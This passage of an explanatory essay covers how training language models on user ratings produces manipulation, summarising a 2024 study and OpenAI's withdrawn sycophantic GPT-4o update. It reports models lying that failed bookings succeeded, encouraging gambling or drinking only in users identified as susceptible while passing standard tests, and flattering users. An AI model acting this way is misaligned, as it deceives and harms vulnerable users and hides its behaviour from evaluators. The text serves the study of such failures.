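Some of the praise was unsuitable for training even when correctly labelled. Users in one dataset often praised the model for going along with their attempts to make it break its rules. Training on that praise would teach the model to comply with such attempts, and collecting more of it would reinforce the behaviour.

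### Learning whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users. These users wanted help with problems such as gambling, asked for advice, discussed politics or tried to book tickets. A second model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the ratings for each conversation and took the top sixteenth as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones. Training then made every reply in the good conversations more likely and every reply in the bad ones less likely, in effect giving each reply in a conversation equal credit.

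The model became manipulative within a few rounds of training. When the booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, because users who heard about the error gave low ratings. It also encouraged users who wanted to keep drinking or gambling when those users rewarded encouragement.

In one experiment, only 2% of users were susceptible, meaning that they gave high ratings for harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A bias shared by so few people would barely affect an average over all users, but it affected the model's behaviour because the model could treat those users differently without lowering its ratings from the other 98%. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change in this model.

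Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by suggesting that the weather in New York might be bad.

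The simulated users were an extreme case because the researchers had instructed some of them to reward harmful advice, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen with real people. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. When Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, it was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm, so it is still unclear how periodic ratings in long conversations would affect manipulation.

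### The withdrawn version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this weakened the influence of the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

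For example, suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs-based reward scores them 0.5 and 0.8. The honest reply wins on the main reward alone, but if the two rewards count equally, the flattering reply wins by 0.65 to 0.60. The flattering reply wins whenever the thumbs-based reward has more than 40% of the total weight.

The account doesn't prove that the thumbs ratings caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause it. OpenAI published no results for a version without the thumbs-based reward. Still, the explanation fits what Kirk and colleagues and Meta's researchers found when they trained on users' reactions. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much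 on short-term feedback.

The checks before release failed partly because they relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, based on signs such as thumbs ratings and usage. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because users had responded well. It later said it would add such a test and would block a release over concerns like the testers', even when user trials looked good.
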